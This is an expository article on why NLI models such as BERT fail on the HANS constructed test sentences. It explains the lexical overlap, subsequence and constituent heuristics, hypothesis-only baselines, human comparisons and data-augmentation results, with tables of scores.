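# Why language models that do well on natural text fail on constructed test sentences: the HANS heuristics and related cases

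## How constructed test sentences differ from natural text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words in context. Researchers commonly measure these models with benchmarks, which are sets of test items with known answers. The items often come from ordinary text or from crowd workers, who are paid small amounts to write sentences online. In the late 2010s, several research groups found that models with high benchmark scores failed on sentences that experimenters had built so that a shortcut and the correct rule gave different answers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the best-known example, HANS, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The models in those first experiments are now long out of date, and the subject includes later models' results on the same tests as much as the original failures.

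### Word probabilities, pretraining and fine-tuning

Given the words "So long and thanks for", a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to *all*, 0.33 to *the*, 0.15 to *your* and 0.08 to *that*, and almost none to *of* or *wasn't* (an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). To produce text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but in English a token is usually a whole word.

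The probabilities come from pretraining on a very large body of text. At first the model predicts no better than chance. After each prediction, the training procedure compares the model's output with the word that came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the error would be smaller in the same context (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Nobody marks subjects and verbs or supplies rules of grammar. BERT, a Google model used in many of the early experiments, was trained slightly differently. Its training hides a word in the middle of a passage and has the model predict it from the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin).

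Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples of one task. For a model that generates text, this can be the same next-word prediction on a much smaller and better dataset, according to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025). For BERT, it usually meant learning to label inputs. The model scored each possible label for an input, and training adjusted its parameters to favor the right one, over hundreds of thousands of examples.

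Changes in how models are trained affect how the older results should be read. In 2019, a fine-tuned model was tested right after training on a large set of examples of the same task, and researchers could search those examples for the source of a mistake. A present-day general-purpose model usually gets the question in a prompt. It has been through pretraining, fine-tuning on many kinds of instructions, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so there is seldom one training set to inspect.

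### Natural language inference

Many of the experiments use natural language inference (NLI), where the task is to label how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their crowd workers the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field," with one hypothesis for each label.

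- **Entailment** (true if the premise is true): "There are animals outdoors."
- **Neutral** (may or may not be true): "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- **Contradiction** (false if the premise is true): "The pets are sitting on a couch."

About 2,500 workers created the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has 570,152 pairs, by reading photo captions without the photos and writing one new caption of each type. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used almost the same procedure for MultiNLI (also called MNLI). It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls and government reports.

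The labels reflect everyday judgement more than formal logic. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat, which the caption setting encourages workers to assume. Workers also disagree about labels. When Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs, all five labels matched for 58% of those pairs, and at least three matched for 98%.

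A corpus of this kind normally supplies both the training examples and the test items. Such a test is in-distribution, while a test that draws on a different source is out-of-distribution. MultiNLI is partly out-of-distribution because half of its genres appear only in the development and test sets, but workers wrote the hypotheses in those genres under much the same instructions as in the training genres.

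### Why a shortcut can go unnoticed

A heuristic, in this literature, is a shortcut that gives the right answer on most common items without following the rule that the task is meant to test. One candidate for NLI is to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that this was true of 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI and only 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, 1,000 pairs will include roughly 29 entailment pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and about one such pair with a different label. A model that applied the shortcut to those 30 pairs would be right about 96% of the time and would get only about one of the 1,000 pairs wrong as a result.

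Suppose a task has two labels, and the shortcut and the rule give different labels for 20 of 1,000 benchmark items. A model that uses only the shortcut gets those 20 wrong and the other 980 right, so it scores 98%. If an experimenter then builds a set in which the labels differ on half the items, the same model scores 50%, with 0% on that half and 100% on the other.

| Model | Benchmark, 2% disagreement | Constructed set, overall | Half where shortcut is right | Half where shortcut is wrong |
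|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the shortcut | 98% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Follows the rule, with random slips on 2% of items | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first two models are indistinguishable on the benchmark because they perform the same on 980 of the items. Their overall scores differ on the constructed set, but the overall score does not distinguish the shortcut from random answering. Scores on each half of the set do, so experimenters report the halves separately.

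In practice, the missing two points would be hard to notice. In SNLI, the majority label differed from the writer's intended label in 6.8% of the checked pairs, so a loss of 2% is well within the noise of the data. If the training examples have the same proportions as the benchmark, the shortcut also gives the correct label for 98% of them, and, as McCoy and colleagues point out, there is then little pressure on the model to learn anything more general.

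A low score on a constructed set gives information about how a model arrives at its answers, but it is not an estimate of how often the model errs in use. The shortcut model in the example is wrong on half of the constructed items but only 2% of ordinary ones.

### An early warning: labels without premises

Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018, a year before HANS, that NLI benchmarks contained usable shortcuts. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so without the premise the classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 34% of the time in SNLI and 35% in MultiNLI. It reached 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI.

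The clues came from the habits of the workers who wrote the sentences. To contradict a caption, they often added a negation such as *nobody* or *no*, or wrote that someone was *sleeping*, which rules out nearly any other activity. *Cat* was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many photos showed dogs. For entailment, the workers replaced specific words with general ones, and *animal* and *outdoors* were among the strongest signs of that label. The example in the workers' instructions also mentioned animals and being outdoors.

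Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of check on ten datasets with a neural network given only the hypothesis. On six of them, the network clearly beat always guessing the most common label, scoring 69% against 34% on SNLI. On one dataset it also beat the best published system, which used both sentences. They proposed including a hypothesis-only baseline with every new NLI dataset.

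Even when the data contain clues to the label, a system that receives both sentences might ignore them. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by splitting the test items into those that their premise-blind classifier had labelled correctly and those that it had not. The strongest of three full NLI systems scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. This suggests heavy reliance on the clues, but it is not conclusive, since the second group may be harder for other reasons too. Discarding the easy items does not solve the problem, because it can create new clues. For example, removing every contradiction that contains *no* makes the word a sign of the other two labels.

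*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers that see only the hypothesis do well on NLI data written by language models, as they do on data written by crowd workers. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists *not*, *nobody* and *never* as the leading signs of contradiction in SNLI.

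### How experimenters build controlled sentences

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have long had methods for isolating one property of a sentence. Their basic tool is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one feature. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models*, give the example "The man drinks coffee everyday" and "The man drink coffee everyday". These differ only in subject-verb agreement, so if a model consistently gives the first type of sentence a higher probability, topic and length can't be the reason. The method needs no fine-tuning and is still in use. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) scores models on a large collection of minimal pairs by comparing the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair.

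For single words, researchers usually convert the probability into surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word in its context:

surprisal(*w*) = −log₂ *p*(*w* | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with probability 0.25 has 2 bits, and a certain word has 0. Each additional bit means the word was half as likely. In the textbook's example, *all* has about 1.2 bits and *that* about 3.6. The surprisal of a phrase is the sum of the surprisals of its words. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, treated surprisal as the model's counterpart to human reading time, which tends to rise at unexpected words.

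A word can have high surprisal simply because it is rare, so researchers compare its surprisal with that of the same word in a baseline sentence that lacks the difficulty under study. One garden-path sentence that Futrell and colleagues used was "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle." Its opening suggests that the dog scratched the vet, but the words *took off* rule out that reading. The baseline adds a comma after *scratched*, which prevents the misreading. The effect is the surprisal of *took off* without the comma minus its surprisal with the comma. If the two values were 9 and 6 bits, the effect would be 3 bits, meaning that leaving out the comma made the words eight times less likely.

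This comparison is still not enough, because a missing comma might raise surprisal for reasons unrelated to the misreading. Futrell and colleagues therefore also varied the verb, using either *scratched*, which can take an object, or *struggled*, which cannot and so should not cause the misreading. If the comma makes a larger difference after *scratched*, the extra difference must have to do with the verb. Each verb appeared with and without the comma, making a set of four sentences, and there were 32 such sets.

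Crossing also controls for vocabulary. In Mandarin, a numeral before a noun requires a classifier, a word that has to suit the noun. Wang and colleagues combined a classifier for songs and a classifier for albums with each of the nouns *song* and *album*, which gave two good sentences and two bad ones. Each noun and each classifier occurs once in a good sentence and once in a bad one, so a model cannot succeed just because one word is more common. They also chose nouns with similar frequencies in the training data.

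Constructed tests can be scored strictly. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension* (2020) used tests of 20 to 30 items each. A model got credit for an item only if its surprisals satisfied every predicted inequality among the conditions, so chance was about 25% rather than 50%.

Experimenters can write such items by hand or generate them from templates. Wang and colleagues wrote about 30 items per test by hand because they thought automatic generation might produce odd meanings that affect the result. Templates produce thousands of items, but experimenters then have to choose the vocabulary carefully. For HANS, McCoy and colleagues used a core set of nouns and verbs that combine into plausible events, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis merely because it described something absurd.

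### Constructed items and adversarial items

Constructed sentences differ from adversarial items, which someone writes or searches for solely to make a particular model fail, though the two are easily confused. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, call both HANS and a benchmark named Adversarial NLI (ANLI) adversarial. The designers of HANS, however, started from a hypothesis about what models do, and they included items on which the suspected shortcut gives the right answer. For ANLI, annotators wrote hypothesis sentences explicitly to defeat a strong model. According to *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), the answer depends on a date in one ANLI item, a number or a comparison in another, and an embedded clause in a third.

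The difference affects what we can infer from a score. If a model errs at random on one item in ten, anyone who tries enough items and keeps only the failures will end up with a set on which the model scores 0%, although it has no systematic weakness. Such a set may still be a hard and useful test for the next model. Madaan and colleagues found that the largest model they tried, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, stayed below 70% on the most difficult part of ANLI, well below its results on older NLI benchmarks. But because the items vary in many ways at once, we cannot tell from this score why the model fails.

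Benjamin Heinzerling drew the same distinction in *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019), when he discussed an experiment by Niven and Kao. BERT had scored 77% on a test of argument comprehension, and 71% when it received only part of each argument, too little to reason from. Niven and Kao then rebalanced the items so that words such as *not* no longer favoured either answer, and BERT's performance fell to chance. They called the new set adversarial. Heinzerling objected to the term because the rebalancing made the cues uninformative rather than misleading.

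## The HANS test and its three heuristics

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to check for three versions of the word-overlap shortcut, which they expected models to learn from NLI training data. Every HANS hypothesis uses only words from its premise, so a model that uses the broadest version answers "entailment" to all 30,000 items and gets half of them wrong.

### The heuristics and how they nest

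The lexical overlap heuristic is the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise, regardless of their order. For example, the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", so the heuristic gives the label "entailment". But the premise is passive and means that the actor paid the doctor, so the correct label is "non-entailment".

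The subsequence heuristic is to assume that a premise entails every unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the run "the actor danced", so the heuristic again gives "entailment". But it was the doctor who danced, and *near the actor* only gives the doctor's location.

The constituent heuristic is the assumption that a premise entails all of its constituents. A constituent is a group of words that forms a grammatical unit, such as a noun phrase or a clause, and corresponds to a branch of the sentence's parse tree. The heuristic fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran." The words *the artist slept* form a complete clause, but the sentence doesn't entail that the artist slept, because the clause follows *if*.

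Every constituent of the premise is an unbroken run of its words, so the subsequence heuristic covers every case that the constituent heuristic covers. The lexical overlap heuristic covers all the cases of both, since any such run consists of words from the premise. The broader heuristics also cover cases that the narrower ones do not. "The actor danced" is an unbroken run in the second example but not a constituent, because *the actor* belongs with *near*. "The doctor paid the actor" uses only words from the premise in the first example but is not an unbroken run, because *was* stands between *doctor* and *paid*.

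### How the training data reward the heuristics

To see whether training on MNLI could lead a model to learn these shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues searched its 392,702 training pairs for cases where each one applies.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share for which "entailment" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7% |
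| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% |

A model that always answers "entailment" when the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis is therefore right on about 89% of such pairs. The counts nest like the heuristics, so the 2,158 include the 1,274, which include the 1,004. Subtracting all the subsequence pairs from all the lexical overlap pairs leaves 1,073 in which the hypothesis takes its words from the premise but not as an unbroken run, and "entailment" is still right on 82% of these.

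The 261 contradicting pairs make up less than 0.07% of the training set, so the shortcut costs a model almost nothing.

Even those 261 pairs may be weaker evidence against the heuristic than they seem. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care." A model could get these pairs right by learning a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever a negation word appears only in the premise. It would not need to work out what the negation applies to, and it could keep using the overlap heuristic everywhere else. That leaves 128 pairs, about one in every 3,000 training pairs, as evidence for the actual rule. One of them has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency."

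*Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (McCoy and Linzen, 2018) gives direct evidence that models learned the negation shortcut. Its pilot study used pairs such as "The Knights believed the story was awful" and "The Knights believed the story." McCoy and Linzen generated 200 pairs and kept the 88 for which at least two of three crowd workers agreed that the sentences made sense and that the label was non-entailment. Five recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and differed only in their pretraining, labelled between 3% and 24% of these pairs correctly. Most of the correct answers came on pairs with a negation word that was irrelevant to the label, such as *no* in "They heard the tapes are of no importance," paired with "They heard the tapes." When McCoy and Linzen removed the negation words, no model scored above 3%.

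McCoy and Linzen suspected that contradicting pairs are rare because crowd workers who need a false sentence are unlikely to write one by cutting a misleading fragment out of the premise. McCoy and colleagues expected the same gap in any NLI dataset that crowd workers produce, since the pairs in MNLI come from many genres and the gap did not seem specific to one.

### Construction of the items

McCoy and colleagues generated the items from 30 templates, sentence frames with open slots. One template pairs the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" with the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. Filling the slots gives pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran." Each heuristic has ten templates, five for which "entailment" is correct and five for which it is not. Each template has 1,000 items, so the two labels are equally common overall and within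 each heuristic.

The three heuristics are nested, so an item that fits a narrower one also fits the broader ones. The designers therefore assigned each item to the narrowest heuristic it fits. In the lexical overlap items, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of words from the premise, and in the subsequence items it is never a constituent of the premise.

The core nouns mostly name people, such as doctors, senators and tourists, and the core verbs mostly name things that any of them might plausibly do. This matters most for items that reverse the roles, because "The lawyer visited the doctors" is as likely as "The doctors visited the lawyer."

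HANS also controls for how verbs are used in the training data. *Believed* can take a noun phrase ("believed the lawyer") or a whole clause ("believed the lawyer saw the officer"), and linguists call these the verb's frames. If *believed* appeared only with a noun phrase in the training data, a model might fail on the clause version because the usage was new. For templates that depend on such frames, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in every frame the item needs. A few of these templates come from research on garden-path sentences.

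### Results for four models

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, and chose three of them for the way they represent a sentence.

- The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words in the hypothesis with words in the premise and has no information about word order, which makes it a bag-of-words model.
- ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) is a recurrent network that processes the words in sequence.
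- SPINN (Stack-augmented Parser-Interpreter Neural Network) receives a parse tree along with the sentence and combines phrases according to the tree.
- BERT was then among the best models on MNLI, and the only one of the four with large-scale pretraining.

They expected DA to favor the lexical overlap heuristic, ESIM the subsequence heuristic and SPINN the constituent heuristic. The exact scores, in percent, were as follows.

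| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT had the highest MNLI score, 84.1%. On HANS, all four models got at least 93% of the items right where the heuristics give the correct answer. Nine of the twelve scores were under 10% where the heuristics give the wrong answer, and none was above 16%. Every model averaged between 50% and 55% over both halves, which on its own would look like guessing. *UNMASK* (2026) reports similar results for a recent run of BERT, which scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the lexical overlap items that are not entailed.

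Something about the HANS items in particular led the models to answer "entailment". They can't have had a general habit of giving that answer, because a model that always did so would be right on only about a third of MNLI.

It is harder to tell which of the three heuristics a model used. All of the designs failed on all three kinds of item, and lexical overlap alone would produce that result. It must be the explanation for DA, which has no access to word order and so has to treat "The lawyer visited the doctors" and "The doctors visited the lawyer" as identical. ESIM has access to word order, but its scores are almost the same as DA's.

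BERT did worse on the subsequence items (4%) than on the constituent items (16%), although every constituent is also a subsequence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence templates may be harder, or that BERT may have learned a broad heuristic with some exceptions.

### BERT's results by construction

BERT's averages combine very different scores on individual templates. On lexical overlap items where the premise does not entail the hypothesis, it scored 39% for conjunctions, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor." It scored 25% for prepositional phrases and 18% for relative clauses. It scored 0% for passives and for simple swaps of subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" with the hypothesis "The artist mentioned the senators." On the constituent items, it scored 49% for clauses introduced by *if*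 and similar words.

These figures can overstate how well a model understands the sentences. If BERT avoided answering "entailment" for some construction regardless of the right answer, it would score higher on the items that are not entailed without understanding them any better. Several pairs of templates share a construction but differ in the correct label, so comparing BERT's answers within a pair can show whether it did this. The next table gives the share of items that BERT labeled "entailment", calculated from the accuracies that McCoy and colleagues list for each template.

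| Construction | Entailed example | "Entailment" answers | Example not entailed | "Entailment" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | The authors were supported by the tourists → The tourists supported the authors | 100% | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 100% |
| Conjoined nouns | The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors → The secretaries saw the actors | 77% | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 61% |
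| Clause under *because* or *unless* | Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors → The banker ran | 100% | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 50% |
| Main clause beside *although* or *unless* | Although the secretaries slept, the judges danced → The judges danced | 100% | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned → The doctors resigned | 100% |
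| Clause under a verb | The president remembered that the actors performed → The actors performed | 99% | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker → The lawyer saw the banker | 78% |
| *And* or *or* between clauses | The lawyer danced, and the judge supported the doctors → The lawyer danced | 100% | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author → The athletes saw the author | 99% |
| Opening adverb | Certainly the lawyers advised the manager → The lawyers advised the manager | 100% | Probably the artists saw the authors → The artists saw the authors | 92% |

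The 39% on conjunctions overstates how well BERT handled them, because it also withheld "entailment" from 23% of the conjunction items where that label was correct. The difference is only 16 percentage points. BERT distinguished more clearly between clauses under *because* and *unless*. It accepted all of the *because* clauses as entailed but only half of the *unless* clauses, so it had learned something about the difference between these words.

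However, BERT answered "entailment" every time the hypothesis was the main clause of a conditional. This is wrong, because "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" does not establish that the doctor resigned or that the lawyer danced. BERT had therefore not learned how a conditional works. It may have learned that a clause directly after *if* or *unless* is not entailed, which would be another shortcut.

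### How people did on the same items

A low score on HANS would mean little if people found the items just as hard. McCoy and colleagues therefore collected judgments from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They divided HANS into 114 categories by template and key word, and took 20 items from each. Five workers judged each item.

Every worker also answered ten control items. In five, the premise and hypothesis were identical, and in the other five, the hypothesis was the premise with *not* added. The researchers excluded the 105 of 200 workers who missed any control item. The remaining 95 averaged 76% accuracy. Three linguists who did not know the project judged one item per category and averaged 97%.

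Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder for them than ordinary NLI items. Unlike the models, they did about equally well on the entailed items (75%) and the rest (77%). A person who used the overlap heuristic on some items and reasoned correctly on the others would make no mistakes on the entailed items, so an overall score of 76% would require 100% on that half and 52% on the other. Nearly equal scores fit lapses of attention better, because someone who guessed on about half of the items and answered the others correctly would score around 76% on each half.

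The screening does not undermine this argument, because a worker who relied entirely on word overlap would have passed all ten controls. The negated hypotheses contain *did not*, which is missing from their premises. The researchers would have kept such workers, and their answers would have increased the difference between the two scores.

The balance is an average over many constructions, so people may still make the same mistake as the models on some of them. Psycholinguists have found that readers draw the wrong conclusion from some of the garden-path constructions in HANS. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) also notes that the HANS items on which a later model did worst often confuse people.

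### Objections to the scoring and the labels

The models chose among MNLI's three labels, but HANS has only two, so McCoy and colleagues took each model's highest-scoring label and counted both *neutral* and *contradiction* as non-entailment. They merged these labels because many items fit either one. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, which suggests *neutral*. But readers would normally infer that the help went only one way, which is close to how crowd workers use *contradiction*.

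This method can count a model as answering *entailment* even when it gives more probability to the other two labels combined, as with 40% for *entailment*, 35% for *neutral* and 25% for *contradiction*. McCoy and colleagues tried adding the *neutral* and *contradiction* probabilities and found little difference, because the models almost always gave more than half of the probability to a single label. They also retrained all four models with those two labels merged. The results were similar, and BERT's score on the non-entailed overlap items fell from 16% to 4%.

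If anything, merging the labels favors the models. A model that picked one of the three labels at random would be right on two thirds of the items that are not entailed, so the scores in the table are even further below chance than they would be if chance were 50%. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) still uses this convention.

The objection to some of the target labels is stronger. HANS counts "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" as not entailing that the lawyer saw the banker. This is logically correct, since the tourists could be wrong. But Ross and Pavlick (2019), in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, found that people often take such reports as true. They had crowd workers rate conclusions from about 1,500 sentences with 137 verbs, on a scale from −2 (definitely not true) to 2 (definitely true). Given "The GAO has indicated that it is unwilling to compromise,"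 the workers rated the conclusion that the agency was unwilling at 1.7 on average. BERT showed the same tendency more strongly.

Ross and Pavlick distinguish between what a sentence means by itself and what a speaker would normally convey by it, and note that the large NLI datasets favor the second. Gubelmann, Niklaus and Handschuh (2022) make a similar point about MNLI in *A Philosophically-Informed Contribution to the Generalization Problem of Neural Natural Language Inference*. MNLI's instructions called for hypotheses that are "definitely correct", but many of its pairs involve reasonable conclusions that could still be false. In one pair labelled as a contradiction, a speaker insists that they have no proof, and the hypothesis says that they had proof all along. Both could be true if the speaker is lying. HANS therefore holds models to a stricter standard than the data they learned from.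 The linguists' 97% does not remove this concern, because linguists have practice in applying the strict standard.

However, the objection applies mainly to two templates, the one with reporting verbs and the one with adverbs such as *probably*. BERT's accuracy averaged 12.1% over all 15 templates in which the first sentence does not entail the second, and 11.7% without these two. Even by everyday standards, "The senators mentioned the artist" does not imply "The artist mentioned the senators," and BERT got every item of that kind wrong.

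Another objection is that HANS sentences look very different from the training data. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) describes MNLI-style training sentences as often having 20 or 30 tokens and sharing only one or two with the other sentence in the pair, while HANS sentences are shorter and share nearly all of their tokens. A model might therefore fail because the sentences are unfamiliar.

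The same failure occurs in sentences written by crowd workers, not only in template sentences. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained BERT on MNLI and sorted the pairs in SNLI by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. Where the premise contained every hypothesis word, BERT scored 99.7% on the entailed pairs and 13.3% on the non-entailed pairs. In one non-entailed pair, a young lady hugs an old man in the premise, and a young man hugs him in the hypothesis.

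The same experiment suggests that HANS measures a bias specific to complete overlap. When the overlap was at least 80% but not complete, BERT scored 92.9% on the entailed pairs and 83.0% on the others, so the strong bias was gone. This is probably because a new word in the hypothesis often shows that it isn't entailed. If the premise has two men reaching for a basketball and the hypothesis has two women, a model can detect the mismatch without working out who did what. When the overlap is complete, only the structure of the sentence shows whether the hypothesis follows.

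### The argument that BERT had the information but did not use it

BERT could have failed on HANS because it had no usable representation of sentence structure, or because its training on MNLI did not connect that structure with the task. McCoy and colleagues argue for the second explanation, mainly on the basis of earlier tests of subject-verb agreement. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) tested pretrained BERT models on natural sentences, sentences whose content words were replaced with random words of the same grammatical type, and hand-constructed sentences. BERT did well, and to make a verb agree with its subject, a model must at least distinguish the subject from other nouns, such as the object.

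The swap items require that distinction, yet BERT scored 0% on them. McCoy and colleagues think fine-tuning is unlikely to have erased the information, because MNLI is tiny compared with BERT's pretraining text. In their view, BERT could still distinguish subjects from objects, but fine-tuning on MNLI did too little to train it to use the difference when judging entailment.

Rajaee and colleagues later found support for part of this account. They tested BERT before any fine-tuning by presenting NLI pairs as a fill-in-the-blank task, and found that it had no preference for either label on pairs with high overlap. A preference for "entailment" appeared after only a few training examples. This suggests that the bias came from learning the task rather than from pretraining.

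SPINN's results weakly support the same conclusion. It learned from the same MNLI pairs as DA and ESIM but scored 11% on the constituent items that are not entailed, compared with 3% for DA and 1% for ESIM. McCoy and colleagues conclude that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics, which a model with a parse tree can use. But SPINN also scored lowest of the four models on the entailed constituent items, so some of its gain may come from answering "entailment" less often.

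McCoy and colleagues found stronger evidence by retraining BERT. When they added examples built like those in HANS to the training set, BERT scored close to 100% on the test, so its architecture had not caused its earlier failures.

The argument is weakest in moving from agreement to inference. Goldberg tested BERT before fine-tuning, and McCoy and colleagues did not repeat the agreement tests on the model that failed on HANS. Agreement also requires less than inference, because a model can find the noun that determines whether a verb is singular or plural without representing who acted on whom in a form that it can compare across two sentences. BERT's success with agreement therefore makes it likely that the relevant information was present, but does not show how much BERT still had to learn in fine-tuning before it could apply that information to a pair of sentences.

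## What made models keep or drop the overlap heuristic

If BERT already represented sentence structure but had not learned to use it for inference, better training data should fix the problem. Adding HANS-like examples did fix it, but those examples came from the same templates as the test, so BERT might have memorized the templates. Researchers then varied the added examples, the random choices in training, the rare counterexamples in MNLI, model size and training length.

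### Adding examples from the HANS templates

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples to MNLI, about 8% of its original size. The new examples used the same 30 templates as HANS but repeated none of its items. After training on the enlarged set, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS and 84.4% on MNLI, up from 84.1%. DA, which has no access to word order, still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap items right, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72% to 66%.

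To check whether the models had memorized templates, McCoy and colleagues trained each model five more times, each time leaving out six templates and testing the model on those six. In seven cases, they left out an entailed template and its non-entailed counterpart in the same run, so BERT's answers to the two can again be compared. The percentages below are calculated from BERT's accuracy on each template.

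| Withheld construction | "Entailment" answers where correct | "Entailment" answers where wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases (overlap items) | 100% | 3% |
| Relative clauses (overlap items) | 100% | 16% |
| Opening adverbs, such as *certainly* and *probably* | 96% | 16% |
| *And* or *or* between clauses | 100% | 56% |
| Clause under a verb, such as *remembered* and *said* | 43% | 2% |
| Main clause beside *although* or *unless* | 97% | 83% |
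| Clause under *because* or *unless* | 3% | 0% |

The added examples clearly improved BERT's handling of adverbs. Before the additions, BERT had wrongly accepted 92% of the conclusions from sentences with adverbs like *probably*. The added examples included neither adverb template, so BERT must have learned the difference between *certainly* and *probably* elsewhere, and the other new examples led it to use that difference.

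The last row shows a failure, even though BERT scored 100% on the *unless* items. It also rejected nearly all of the *because* items, which it had accepted every time before the additions.

When all the passives in the added training data had the same label, BERT gave that label to every passive of the withheld type. In one run, the added passives were all non-entailed, and BERT's score on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. In another, they were all entailed, and BERT scored 0% on non-entailed passives. McCoy and colleagues suggest that in the first run BERT learned a new shortcut, treating a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment, which was correct for every added passive.

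They also tried another group's test, which used different vocabulary and included comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog." With the added examples, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed items rose from 28% to 73% for short items, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. They suspect that the long items improved less because most HANS sentences are short.

### Adding a few hundred examples of one construction

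*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT failed because it lacked syntactic information or because it had the information but did not connect it to the task. If it had the information, a few examples of one construction should improve its accuracy on others too. If it lacked the information, it would need many examples of each construction, and training on one would help little with the others.

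Min and colleagues made their examples from MNLI sentences rather than templates. Their most effective method used an MNLI hypothesis as the new premise and swapped its subject and object to make the new hypothesis. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection," with the label "neutral." Some of the new sentences were odd, and some labels were doubtful, since if a buyer met a seller, the seller also met the buyer. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training data and trained BERT 15 times at each size. The table gives average accuracy on HANS; the column without added pairs is averaged over 100 runs.

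| HANS items | Correct label | None added | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | Not entailed | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrases | Not entailed | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clauses | Not entailed | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Conjunctions | Not entailed | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
| Passives | Not entailed | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| All overlap items | Not entailed | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
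| All overlap items | Entailed | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| All subsequence items | Not entailed | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| All constituent items | Not entailed | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |

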